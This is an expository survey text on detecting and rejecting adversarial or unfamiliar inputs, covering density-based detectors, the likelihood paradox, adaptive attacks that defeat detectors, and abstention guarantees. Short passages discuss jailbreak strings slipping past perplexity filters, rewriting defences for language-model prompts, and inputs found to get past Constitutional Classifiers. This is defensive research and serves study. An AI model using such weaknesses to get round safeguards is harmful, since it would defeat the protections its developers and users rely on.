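More training data changes what a model does in sparse regions. A developer can also leave those regions as they are and have the system decline to answer there. Christopher Bishop proposed this in 1994, and it takes three steps:

1. Fit a density model to the training inputs, ignoring their labels. The model estimates the density p(x) at any input x.
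2. Decide what share of ordinary inputs the system may wrongly turn away, say 1%, and set the threshold so that 1% of held-out ordinary inputs fall below it. With 10,000 held-out images, the threshold is roughly the 100th-lowest density.
3. Refuse to classify any new input whose density is below the threshold.

The developer then knows the false-alarm rate in advance, but not what share of bad inputs the detector will catch. Even a 1% false-alarm rate can be too high. If one input in 10,000 is an attack, a detector that catches every attack still raises about 100 false alarms per attack.

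### The main scores

The most direct score is the likelihood from a generative model. A model called PixelCNN goes through an image one colour value at a time and predicts each value from the ones before it:

$$p(x)=\prod_i p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

A *normalizing flow* is a reversible function that turns images into bell-curve noise. The density of an image is the density of its noise, corrected for how much the function stretches or squeezes space near the image. Researchers often report likelihood in *bits per dimension*, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of input values, so fewer bits mean a higher likelihood.

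Other scores use a classifier's internal features φ(x), the outputs of one of its later layers. A kernel density estimate puts a small bump around the features of each training example and adds up the bumps. The Mahalanobis score, which Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) examine in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, measures the distance to the nearest class centre μ_c:

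$$\min_c\;(\varphi(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\varphi(x)-\mu_c)$$

Σ is the covariance of the training features, so a deviation counts for more in a direction where those features hardly vary.

*Local intrinsic dimensionality* (LID) uses the distances r₁ to r_k from an input to its k nearest neighbours:

$$\mathrm{LID}(x)=\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_k}{r_i}\right)^{-1}$$

Neighbours at nearly equal distances give a high estimate of the local dimension, as in the neighbour method that Salvatore and colleagues used. Ma and colleagues found in 2018 that adversarial examples tend to have higher estimates than ordinary images.

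For text, the usual score is *perplexity*, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a language model gives each token. A perplexity of 20 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Some automated jailbreaks add a string of apparently random tokens to a request, and the string has a very high perplexity. But in a 1,000-token prompt with a perplexity of 20, replacing 20 tokens with a string whose perplexity is 5,000 raises the overall perplexity only to about 22. A detector therefore has to score short stretches separately, and it will still miss a harmful request written in fluent English.

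### PixelDefend

*PixelDefend* (Song et al., 2017) made the clearest early case for using density as a defence. Song and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples fool classifiers mainly because they lie where the training distribution has low probability. To test this, they trained a PixelCNN on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, then attacked a separate classifier by changing pixel values by up to 8 out of 255. The PixelCNN had no information about the classifier or the attacks, yet it typically gave attacked images a likelihood several orders of magnitude lower than that of ordinary ones.

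They turned this into a statistical test. For a new image, let T be the number of the N training images whose likelihood is no higher than the new image's. The p-value is

$$p=\frac{T+1}{N+1}$$

With 50,000 training images, an image less likely than all of them gets a p-value of 1/50,001. If new images come from the same source as the training images, every rank is equally likely, so flagging p-values below 0.01 wrongly flags about 1% of them. As expected, the p-values of ordinary test images were spread almost evenly. The test worked best on attacks that made larger changes. It was weaker against two attacks that search for the smallest change that fools the classifier, though their images still had clearly unusual p-values.

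Random noise of the same maximum size also gave images a low likelihood, but the classifier still got 87% of the noisy images right, compared with 92% without noise. Low density therefore can't fully explain the errors, and a detector based on it would reject many images that the classifier classifies correctly.

Song and colleagues also wanted to label attacked images correctly, so they built a purifier. It replaces each colour value in an image in turn with the most probable value, according to the PixelCNN, within 16 steps of the original. The classifier then labels the result. Under the strongest attack they tried, purification raised an ordinary network's accuracy from 0% to 46%, but it lowered accuracy on unattacked images from 92% to 85%. Combining a version of the purifier with a network trained on single-step attacks gave 70%, compared with 32% for the best defence without purification.

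Those attacks targeted the classifier alone. Song and colleagues also tried to attack the whole system, but the gradient vanished as it passed back through the many purification steps. Ten hours of computing produced 100 images, none of which fooled the system. They released their code and invited others to attack it.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes an attack on PixelDefend's image purifier. A purified image is always close to the original, so the attack runs the purifier normally but calculates the gradient as if the purifier left the image unchanged. This reduced accuracy to 9%. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network gave no more robustness than adversarial training alone.

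This attack defeated the purifier but did not test the p-value detector. It is still evidence against the idea behind both, because the purifier is designed to move images towards higher likelihood and the network still misclassified nearly all of them. Athalye and colleagues also studied a similar defence that replaces each MNIST digit with the closest image a generator can produce. They found adversarial examples among the generator's outputs, which even a perfect version of that defence would leave unchanged.

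They also examined the LID score, which missed adversarial examples that the classifier got wrong with high confidence, even when the attacker had ignored the detector. Ma and colleagues had not intended the score as a defence but had argued that it was hard to evade.

### Unfamiliar images with a higher likelihood

The PixelDefend test flags only images with unusually low likelihood. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) asked in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* whether unfamiliar images have low likelihood when no attacker is involved. They trained Glow, a flow model, on CIFAR-10, whose pictures show animals and vehicles, and scored photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. The CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.389, where fewer bits mean higher density. Over an image's 3,072 values, that gap corresponds to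 a density about 10^994 times as high for the house numbers.

The result was the same for a PixelCNN, the kind of model PixelDefend uses, so a test that rejects only low likelihoods would accept most house numbers as ordinary. Averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models did not change the result, which also held at every stage of training. Images of a single uniform colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits. The method worked in the other direction, since a model trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 images a lower likelihood.

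Nalisnick and colleagues concluded that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. The two datasets have roughly the same average colours, but SVHN's images of house numbers vary less around that average. A model that spreads its probability widely enough to cover CIFAR-10's varied photographs has its highest density near the average, where the plainer images lie. When the researchers made images greyer as a check, the likelihood the model assigned to them rose.

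The low-contrast digits on which Zhang and colleagues' network was not robust also have pixel values that vary less than those of ordinary digits, so a likelihood threshold may well fail to flag them.

### The densest point is not a typical point

A bell curve in many dimensions behaves the same way. Suppose each of 3,072 values follows an independent bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density is highest when every value is 0, and at distance r from that point it is lower by a factor of e^(r²/2).

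The squared distance of a random sample from the centre is the sum of 3,072 squared values that average 1 each, so a typical distance is √3072, or about 55 standard deviations. The distance varies by only about 0.7 from sample to sample, so practically all samples lie in a thin shell between 52 and 59 standard deviations from the centre. The probability that a sample lies at less than half the typical distance is below 10^−424.

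The density at the centre is nevertheless about 10^667 times the density in the shell. The shell contains nearly all the samples because its volume is so much larger. If the centre is a uniform grey image, the model will never generate anything like it, but a detector that rejects only low densities will always accept it. Similarly, a model trained on CIFAR-10 gives images of house numbers a high likelihood but never generates them.

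### Density depends on the coordinates

One might hope that a better density model would solve the problem. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that even a perfect one would not, because density depends on how the developer writes the data down. If a reversible function f converts x into a new coordinate z = f(x), then

$$p_Z(z)=\frac{p_X(x)}{\lvert f'(x)\rvert}$$

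Where f spreads points apart, the density falls, and where f pushes them together, it rises.

Suppose a number x follows the standard bell curve, with density p(x). The density is about 0.399 at x = 0 and 0.000134 at x = 4, so a density threshold can flag 4 while accepting 0. Now let z = f(x), where f(x) is the probability of drawing a number below x. The slope of f is p(x), so the density of z is p(x)/p(x) = 1 everywhere between 0 and 1. The points x = 0 and x = 4 become z = 0.5 and z ≈ 0.99997, which have the same density. No information is lost, since z can be converted back to x, but a density threshold can no longer separate the ordinary value from the extreme one.

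Le Lan and Dinh extend this to any number of dimensions, and show that a suitable change of coordinates can give each point almost any density. They also construct a failure in ordinary pixel colours. Nearly all the pixels are various shades of near-black, about one in 1,000 is white, and one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey. The white pixels all fall in such a small range of colours that their density equals that of the near-black ones. A density threshold therefore flags only the dark grey pixels, whereas a person would pick out the white ones as odd.

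Le Lan and Dinh's argument shows that a density threshold relies on an assumption about the coordinates, and the house numbers are a case where that assumption fails. It doesn't prove that density fails for photographs in the usual pixel coordinates. Nobody stores photographs in coordinates designed to defeat a detector, and an ε-ball also depends on the choice of coordinates. Models of text or 8-bit images assign probabilities to separate items, and converting coordinates doesn't change those probabilities. Le Lan and Dinh reply that the choice of units has a similar effect. The probabilities for text, for example, depend on how a tokenizer divides it.

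### Typicality, ratios and geometry

If typical samples lie in a shell, a detector could check whether an input is in the shell. In 2019, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues proposed such a test in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*. It flags a batch of M inputs if

$$\left\lvert \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}-\log p(x_m)\;-\;H\right\rvert > \epsilon$$

where H is the *entropy*, the average of −log p(x) over ordinary data, and ε here is a threshold, not an attacker's budget. Likelihoods that are too high now count as suspicious as well. To set the threshold, they drew many random batches of held-out ordinary images and chose a value that 99% of the batches stayed within.

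With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images and 100% of batches of ten, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It failed when Glow was trained on photographs of faces and the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-10, because the two sets had almost the same average likelihood. Testing in batches is also of limited use against an attacker, who can send a single bad input among many ordinary ones. Typicality depends on the coordinates, as density does, and in Le Lan and Dinh's converted coordinates every point is equally typical.

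A *likelihood ratio* avoids the problem of coordinates by dividing the density under the main model by the density under a background model. Stretching the coordinates changes both densities by the same factor, which cancels out. Jie Ren and colleagues train the background model on distorted copies of the data. Serrà and colleagues make a related correction, using the size of the compressed image file to allow for the high likelihoods that simple images get.

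Li and colleagues explain why a ratio is the right quantity. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is unfamiliar depend on p(x | unfamiliar)/p(x), which p(x) alone doesn't determine. In their example, ordinary data follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar data follow one centred on 2. Detectors are usually scored by *AUROC*, the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a more suspicious score than a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 50%. Scoring inputs by the exact density of the ordinary data gives only 85.5%, because it treats −2 as being as suspicious as 2. Scoring them by x itself, which ranks inputs as the ratio does, gives 92.1%. To use the ratio, someone has to say in advance what unfamiliar inputs are like, and an attacker can choose inputs that don't fit the description.

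Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, start from the fact that probability is density times volume. Suppose a three-dimensional model draws 99.9% of its samples from a thin sheet and 0.1% from a thin thread. If the standard deviation is 1 in the long directions and 0.0001 in the thin ones, the peak density is ten times as high on the thread as on the sheet. House numbers are simpler than CIFAR-10 photographs, so a model trained on the photographs may likewise give house numbers high density in a region with almost no volume.

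Their detector therefore estimates the dimension of the model's learned manifold around an input and flags the input if either its likelihood or this dimension is low. The dimension estimate is called LID, as is Ma and colleagues' score, but their score is based on distances between real examples, and a high value is suspicious. With a flow trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC rose from 6.3% to 93.6% for house numbers, but only from 39.1% to 65.5% for faces. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they assume the best pair of thresholds for each false-alarm rate, which can't be found without examples of the unfamiliar images.

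Researchers still dispute the cause of the paradox. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath argued in 2021 that the models estimate density badly, since photographs and house numbers hardly overlap and a correct model would give house numbers almost no density. Le Lan and Dinh doubt that such sets are completely separate, because even slight noise makes them overlap. Kamkari and colleagues found that the models also gave higher likelihoods to house numbers than to images the models had generated themselves. They regard this as evidence against the explanation that the models estimate density badly.

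### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) compares the main scores on ten pairs of image collections. The table gives the AUROC for four pairs, with the training collection listed first. The typicality row uses the entropy-based score.

| Score | CIFAR-10, house numbers | CIFAR-10, faces | Faces, CIFAR-10 | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST |
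|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 2.6% | 63.5% | 58.2% | 97.9% |
| Complexity correction | 79.4% | 62.5% | 57.4% | 34.1% |
| Typicality | 88.7% | 36.3% | 60.8% | 96.9% |
| Likelihood ratio | 85.1% | 70.2% | 18.3% | 8.7% |
| Similarity in pretrained features | 99.5% | 98.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Each correction helps with house numbers but does worse than chance on some other pair of datasets. Kamkari and colleagues had seen the same problem with a flow trained on house numbers. Plain likelihood detected CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 98.7%, while the likelihood ratio scored 30.2%. A developer who doesn't know what kind of unfamiliar input to expect can't tell which score to use.

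Kim and Yoon explain the pattern with a formula that Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem had derived. Let P be the ordinary data, Q the unfamiliar data and p_θ the model. The average gap in log-likelihood between them is

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log p_\theta]-\mathbb{E}_Q[\log p_\theta] = D(Q\Vert p_\theta)-D(P\Vert p_\theta)+H(Q)-H(P)$$

D measures how badly the model fits each kind of data and is never negative. H is the entropy, which is larger for more varied data. Even if the model fits the ordinary data perfectly, so that D(P‖p_θ) is zero, the unfamiliar data score higher on average whenever their entropy is lower than that of the ordinary data by more than D(Q‖p_θ).

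To counter this, Kim and Yoon add random noise to each image before scoring it, with more noise for images that are less similar to the training set. They measure similarity with the features of a network trained on ImageNet. The noise raises the entropy and lowers the likelihood, and the AUROC for house numbers rose to 99.2%. But scoring only the noise, without the image, gave 99.4%, and using similarity without any density model gave 99.5%. On these pairs, the detection performance therefore came almost entirely from the pretrained features.

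A better density model doesn't reliably make a better detector. Li and colleagues fitted bell curves to the features of an ImageNet classifier, and detection steadily improved as they deliberately made the fit worse. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) found that partly trained generative models did at least as well as fully trained ones, and mostly better. These results are hard to explain if low density is what makes an input unfamiliar.

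Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, defend using likelihood to detect unfamiliar inputs. They attribute its failures to properties of pixel space, and found that a diffusion model's likelihood matched the best detectors when applied to the features of a pretrained network. This fits Le Lan and Dinh's argument, because moving from pixels to features changes the coordinates, and a pretrained network's features correspond more closely to the differences people care about.

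Features can also leave out information needed to detect unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, then showed it dogs. Its training hadn't required it to separate dogs from cats, so their features overlapped, and the Mahalanobis score detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 53.7%. Larger networks trained on more images do better. But even with features from a very large network, a linear classifier trained on examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images had an AUROC below 95% on a hard test. A detector built on features also inherits the weaknesses of the network that computes them. An attacker who can change the label a network gives an image by adding a faint pattern can try to change the image's features in the same way.

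## Whether detection holds against an attacker who knows the detector

A detector is a trained model, or a score calculated from one, so it has rarely explored regions of its own. Its developers fit it to ordinary inputs and sometimes to a few kinds of attack, and its output on anything else depends on how it happens to generalise. An attacker who knows the detector needs an input that the classifier gets wrong and the detector accepts. Finding one is harder than fooling the classifier alone, but an ordinary network has broad regions of wrong answers next to almost every photograph, which gives the attacker a huge number of inputs to choose from. The attacker can search among them using the detector's gradient.

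In practice, the attacker adds one term to the usual attack:

$$\min_{x'}\; \lVert x'-x\rVert_2^2 + c\,\bigl(L_{\text{class}}(x') + L_{\text{detect}}(x')\bigr)$$

Here x is the original image and x′ is the altered one. L_class stays high until the classifier gives the label the attacker wants, and L_detect stays high until the detector accepts the image. The constant c sets how much extra change the attacker will tolerate to fool both the classifier and the detector.

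### Ten early detectors

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tailored attacks to ten detectors from seven papers and evaded all ten. Five gave no extra robustness, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images such as MNIST digits.

One of the ten was a network with an extra class for adversarial examples. On MNIST it caught 98.5% of attacks by someone who didn't know about that class. When Carlini and Wagner took the extra class into account, their attacks succeeded every time, and the average ℓ2 change they needed rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. Without access to the network's parameters, they could attack a copy trained on different digit images and fool the original 98% of the time, the same rate as with no defence.

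Another detector used a kernel density estimate on the outputs of the network's last hidden layer. It failed on CIFAR-10 even against an attack that wasn't designed to evade it, because 80% of the attacked images had a higher estimated density than the originals. It did better on MNIST, where evading it took an average change of 3.81, large enough for people to begin to notice.

Some apparent signs of an attack were artifacts of the dataset. Attacked MNIST digits varied more than ordinary ones in directions where digits hardly vary. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the pixels around the border, which are almost always black in real digits. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, and even on MNIST an attacker can leave the border pixels unchanged.

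A poorly designed attack can also make a detector seem more robust than it is. One detector switched off random units in the network and flagged images whose labels then varied. It still caught 60% of the images in Carlini and Wagner's first attack because their loss function guided the search poorly. They defeated the detector after designing a different loss.

### Newer detectors

Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, tested 16 detectors that developers can add to a finished classifier without retraining it. The attacks targeted only the classifier, which is the easiest kind of test for a detector. On ImageNet, with PGD changes of up to 4/255, 12 of the 16 had an AUROC of about 5% or less, where guessing gives 50%. These detectors nearly always rated attacked photographs as more ordinary than unaltered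 ones.

A likely reason is that PGD keeps going until the network is very confident in the wrong class, and many of these scores use confidence as a sign of familiarity. A defender could catch nearly all of these attacks by reversing the scores. But the reversed scores would do worse than guessing against DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change that alters the label, because the same 12 detectors had AUROCs between 55% and 66% against it.

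The two best detectors used the Mahalanobis distance. They scored 99.95% and 95.2% against PGD but only 49.2% and 65.1% against DeepFool.

In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (NeurIPS 2022), Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues tested detectors against attacks that target the detector itself. Each detector had to tell CIFAR-10 images from those in eight other collections, such as pictures of flowers and places. The attacker could change any colour value by up to 8/255 to make unfamiliar images look ordinary, ordinary images look unfamiliar, or both. The table gives the AUROC for three detectors.

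| Detector | No attack | Ordinary images attacked | Unfamiliar images attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, ordinary network | 99.5% | 13.6% | 49.5% | 0.0% |
| Best earlier method when both are attacked | 82.1% | 61.3% | 64.8% | 41.5% |
| The team's own detector | 94.3% | 83.7% | 86.2% | 69.3% |

When the attacker could alter both kinds of image, every detector except the team's own did worse than guessing. This is a severe test because the attacker can move the two kinds towards each other, which in effect doubles the perturbation budget. When the attacker could alter only one kind, several adversarially trained detectors stayed above 50%. Attacks on ordinary images matter too, because an attacker may want to flood a system with false alarms.

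The team trained its detector on attacked CIFAR-10 images, attacked pictures of food, and a generator's imitations of ordinary features. The detector's score of 69.3% is an upper bound because only the team's own attacks were tested against it. On CIFAR-100 it scored 55.3%, little better than guessing.

The study also found that one earlier defence had an AUROC of 81.3% when the attack targeted its classifier and 54.4% when it targeted the detector. The results of Lorenz and colleagues are therefore probably too favourable to the 16 detectors, even though most of them performed poorly.

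### What a strong detector would imply

These failures don't prove that every detector must fail. A theorem shows what a successful detector would imply, and a simple case illustrates the idea. Suppose every pixel in a set of digit images is either 0 (black) or 1 (white). A classifier can undo any change smaller than 0.5 per pixel by rounding, but at 0.5 an attacker can turn every pixel the same grey. A detector that rejects any image with a grey pixel is safe against all changes smaller than 1, twice the classifier's limit, because no such change can turn a black pixel white.

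Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that rejection can never gain more than this factor of two, at least for a defender with unlimited computing power. Tramèr treats the detector and classifier as one system that gives each input a label or rejects it. The system is robust on an image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every altered image within ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects. Anyone who has such a system can build a classifier that never rejects. Given an altered image within ε/2 of x, the classifier works as follows:

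1. Run the system on the altered image. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects, search all images within ε/2 of the altered one for an image that the system accepts, and return that image's label.

The search always succeeds, because x itself is within ε/2 of the altered image and the system accepts x. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so its label is correct. The new classifier is therefore robust at distance ε/2. By the same argument, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

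Nobody could run this classifier, because for a CIFAR-10 detector that is robust at 8/255, it would have to search all changes of up to 4 steps in each colour value, or 9 to the power 3,072 images. But building it requires no further training data, so a strong claim about a detector is also a claim about how robust a classifier one can get from the same data.

Tramèr used this result to check 14 published detectors and found that 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known. One detector had a reported robust accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-10 for ℓ2 changes of up to 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, but the best known classifier had 30%. Most of the 14 had been tested only against fixed attacks that ignored the detector, so the reported figures are more likely to be overestimates than evidence of 12 breakthroughs. The best classifier on the RobustBench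 leaderboard now has 75.28% robust accuracy at 8/255, so the same check casts doubt on any CIFAR-10 detector reported to have much more than 75% at 16/255, though a claim that passes the check can still be wrong.

Tramèr treats a detection claim as probably false if it implies a classifier more robust than any known one. This assumes that extra computation can't add much robustness without extra data. His evidence was that adversarially trained networks already fit their training images perfectly under attack, so data seemed to be the limit. Later gains from generated images weaken this argument, because some of them came from extra computation without any new data. However, Tramèr's classifier uses all its extra computation after training, and nobody has gained much robustness that way.

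The theorem doesn't rule out good detectors. If people can label slightly altered photographs correctly, a robust classifier exists. Tramèr also proved the theorem's converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects an input whenever any input within ε/2 of it gets a different label. If it accepted an altered image with the wrong label, the point halfway between that image and the original would need both the wrong label and the correct one.

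This detector is practical for networks with certificates. Prach and Lampert's 1-Lipschitz network has 61.7% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 distance of 36/255. If it rejects every input it can't certify at that distance, it has at least 61.7% robust accuracy with rejection at 72/255, but it also rejects or mislabels up to 38.3% of ordinary images. Tramèr found a similar match between published results for ℓ∞ changes. One classifier had 39% certified accuracy at 4/255, and an efficient detector had 37% at 8/255.

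The theorem also leaves open whether detection takes much less computation than classification. In the cryptographic tasks of Bubeck and colleagues, learning a robust classifier is computationally hard. Learning a robust detector for such a task might still be easy. That would not contradict the hardness result, because the detector would imply only an inefficient classifier.

### Guarantees for learners that may abstain

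Tramèr's theorem covers attackers who make small changes. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies what abstention can guarantee when an attacker may submit any input. It begins with a simple case in which inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label is "high" above some unknown cut-off and "low" below it. The learner sees the correct label after each answer. If it has to answer every time, an attacker can keep choosing numbers between the highest known "low" and the lowest known "high", and force mistakes in proportion to the number of rounds.

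A learner that abstains inside that gap never makes a mistake. Ordinary inputs keep narrowing the gap, so the learner abstains on at most about 2 ln T of them over T rounds, or about 28 over a million rounds.

But abstaining whenever in any doubt doesn't work for most kinds of rule. Suppose the label is "yes" inside some hidden interval and "no" elsewhere, and every training example is a "no". The interval could be anywhere between the examples, so the learner would have to abstain on every new number.

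*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gets around this by letting the learner see a whole batch of unlabelled test inputs before it decides which to reject. In the interval example, the learner can reject any stretch of numbers that has more than k test inputs and no training examples, and answer "no" everywhere else. It then rejects every test input in the hidden interval if there are more than k of them, and otherwise makes at most k mistakes.

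Examining inputs in batches is essential because an attacker who finds a single mistake in a fixed classifier can submit it repeatedly. One copy may look normal, but the repetition is detectable across a thousand copies.

Their general algorithm, Rejectron, first trains an ordinary classifier h. It then looks for another rule of the same type that agrees with h on all the training data but disagrees with it on a sizeable share of the test inputs. It rejects every input where the two disagree, and repeats until it can find no such rule. If h still made many mistakes on the accepted inputs, the true rule would agree with h on the training data and disagree with it on many test inputs, so the algorithm would not have stopped.

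Rejectron never rejects a training example, and for this reason it rarely rejects new inputs from the same source. Suppose there are n training examples and n test inputs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of test inputs it mislabels and the share of unaltered inputs it would reject are both at most

$$r=\sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n}+\frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\delta}$$

where d is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of points that rules of this type can label in every possible way. A linear classifier with 20 inputs has d = 21. With a million training examples and a million test inputs, r is about 3%. For a linear classifier on CIFAR-10's 3,072 colour values and 50,000 examples, r is above 100%, so the guarantee is empty, and large neural networks typically have far higher VC dimensions.

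Learning with an attacker needs an amount of data roughly proportional to 1/r², compared with roughly 1/r without one. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some types of rule, no algorithm can do better.

The guarantee limits mistakes whatever the attacker submits, including slightly altered photographs, but it doesn't limit how many altered inputs the learner rejects. If an attacker alters every test image, the learner may reject them all. It may also reject unfamiliar inputs that nobody has altered. For example, a system trained on lung scans from before 2019 might reject every scan that shows COVID-19, which is safer than mislabelling them but leaves a doctor to read them.

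The theorem also assumes that some rule of the chosen type is always right. If the best rule is wrong on a share η of inputs, no algorithm can guarantee that errors and wrongful rejections total less than a constant times √η. When η is 1%, this limit is the constant times 10%.

Goel and colleagues have the learner decide on each input as it arrives instead of in a batch, but they assume that it knows the exact distribution of ordinary inputs. An attacker may insert any number of other inputs, always with correct labels, and the learner may abstain on those without penalty. Over T rounds, their algorithm makes at most d² ln T mistakes on average and wrongly abstains on at most 6d ordinary inputs. With d = 21 and a million rounds, these limits are about 6,100 mistakes and 126 wrongful abstentions, however many inputs the attacker inserts.

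This algorithm keeps track of all the rules that fit the labels so far, and measures their variety by the probability that they can label k random ordinary inputs in every possible way. For each new input, it calculates how much variety would remain if the label were "yes" and if it were "no". If at least 60% would remain in both cases, it abstains. Otherwise it chooses the label that preserves more variety. A mistake then removes at least 40% of the variety, so the algorithm can't make many mistakes. It doesn't flag inputs for having low density, though a learner with access to the distribution could. Its measure of variety depends on the probabilities of inputs rather than their densities, so a change of coordinates doesn't affect it.

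Nobody knows the exact distribution of photographs. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, removed the assumption that the distribution is known, but got much weaker guarantees. When their algorithm balances mistakes against wrongful abstentions, both grow roughly in proportion to T^(3/4), where T is the number of rounds. With a million rounds and d = 21, the bound on wrongful abstentions is well over a million, ignoring constants, so it guarantees nothing.

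They proved that even for some very simple types of rule, an attacker can force any learner to make at least √T/32 mistakes or √T/2 wrongful abstentions. Their guarantee for all types of rule with a finite VC dimension also requires the attacker to choose every input in advance. If the attacker can react to the learner's answers, they have proofs only for certain types of rule, including linear classifiers.

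### Repairing inputs instead of rejecting them

A defender can try to repair inputs instead of rejecting them, as PixelDefend's purifier did. DiffPure (Nie et al., 2022) does this with a diffusion model. It adds random noise to the image to drown out the attacker's pattern, then uses the diffusion model to remove the noise step by step before an ordinary classifier labels the result. Adding more noise erases more of the attacker's pattern but also more of the picture.

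To attack the whole system, an attacker needs the gradient through all the denoising steps, which can take an impractical amount of memory. DiffPure's developers saved memory by reconstructing the steps with a numerical solver. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, found that the solver made the attack much weaker. They replaced the denoising process with one that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps, calculated its gradient directly, and averaged over random draws of the noise. DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 fell from 74.38% to 46.84%. A similar defence fell from 75.59% to 24.06%, and a third, which doesn't use diffusion, fell from 47.18% to zero.

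*ADBM* (2024) reports that even the earlier adaptive tests of DiffPure were too weak, and recommends calculating the full gradient despite the extra computation. DiffPure still seems to add real robustness, since an ordinary classifier would have almost none. But its robust accuracy of 46.84% is an upper bound, and is about what Mądry and colleagues achieved with adversarial training in 2017. DiffPure did better against ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5, with 79.45%.

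### A theorem about rewriting prompts

Developers of language models also use repair, for example by having a program rewrite suspicious prompts before the model reads them. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, proved that one class of such programs must fail somewhere. Let f(x) be a score for how harmful the model's response to prompt x is, and call a prompt safe if its score is below a threshold τ. The theorem makes three assumptions:

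- The score and the rewriting are continuous, so similar prompts get similar scores and similar rewrites.
- The program leaves every safe prompt unchanged.
- The space of prompts is connected, which roughly means that one can move gradually from any prompt to any other.

A gradual path from a safe prompt to an unsafe one reaches a first prompt, z, with a score of exactly τ. The program leaves every earlier prompt on the path unchanged. Because the program is continuous, it leaves z unchanged too, so z reaches the model with its score still at τ.

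This failure is very mild, because z is no more harmful than nearby prompts that count as safe. A second theorem gives conditions for a worse one. Suppose rewriting increases the distance between two prompts by at most a factor of K, and lowers a prompt's score by at most s per unit of distance moved. Since z doesn't move, the program can move a prompt at distance t from z by at most (K + 1)t, and so lower its score by at most s(K + 1)t. With K = 2 and s = 1, the score of a prompt at distance 0.1 can fall by at most 0.3, so a prompt that starts 0.5 above the threshold remains unsafe after rewriting.

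Such prompts exist only if the score rises much faster in some direction than it falls in the directions the program moves prompts. A program can also avoid the problem by making more abrupt changes, which means a larger K.

Real prompts are separate strings of tokens, so continuity doesn't literally apply to them. Bhatt and colleagues reply that a finite set of measurements can always be extended to a continuous function. But then z may be a point between real prompts, which nobody could type. They also prove that, for a finite set of prompts, a program that makes every prompt safe and leaves safe ones unchanged must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. A developer might not mind that, since a program could sensibly turn every request for help with a weapon into the same harmless question.

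The theorem doesn't apply to systems that reject inputs outright. Bhatt and colleagues give classifiers that flag suspicious prompts as an example of the defences they have in mind, but they also correctly exclude systems that may reject inputs. A system that passes a prompt unchanged when the prompt's score is below τ and refuses it otherwise jumps at the threshold, so it isn't continuous, as the theorem requires. It leaves every safe prompt unchanged and lets no unsafe prompt through. The theorem also doesn't apply to a program that replaces every unsafe prompt with one fixed safe prompt, for the same reason. DiffPure is outside the theorem for a different reason, since it alters ordinary images too.

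However, a system would need the true score of every prompt to reject perfectly, and developers have only a trained model's estimate. The theorem doesn't apply to Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, because they block prompts and answers instead of rewriting them, but people in the public challenge still found inputs that the classifiers misclassified.

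## Whether smaller regions make failures harder to find

More training data and better detectors usually leave fewer inputs that a system gets wrong. One might expect attackers to need more effort to find those that remain, but that depends on what has become smaller. "Shrinking the region of failures" can refer to a change in any of these quantities:

- *Failure rate:* the probability that a randomly drawn input is a failure. It depends on the source of the inputs, which could be ordinary photographs or random changes to one photograph.
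- *Distance:* the size of the smallest change that turns a given input into a failure.
- *Search cost:* the time, computing power or number of attempts an attacker needs to find a failure deliberately.

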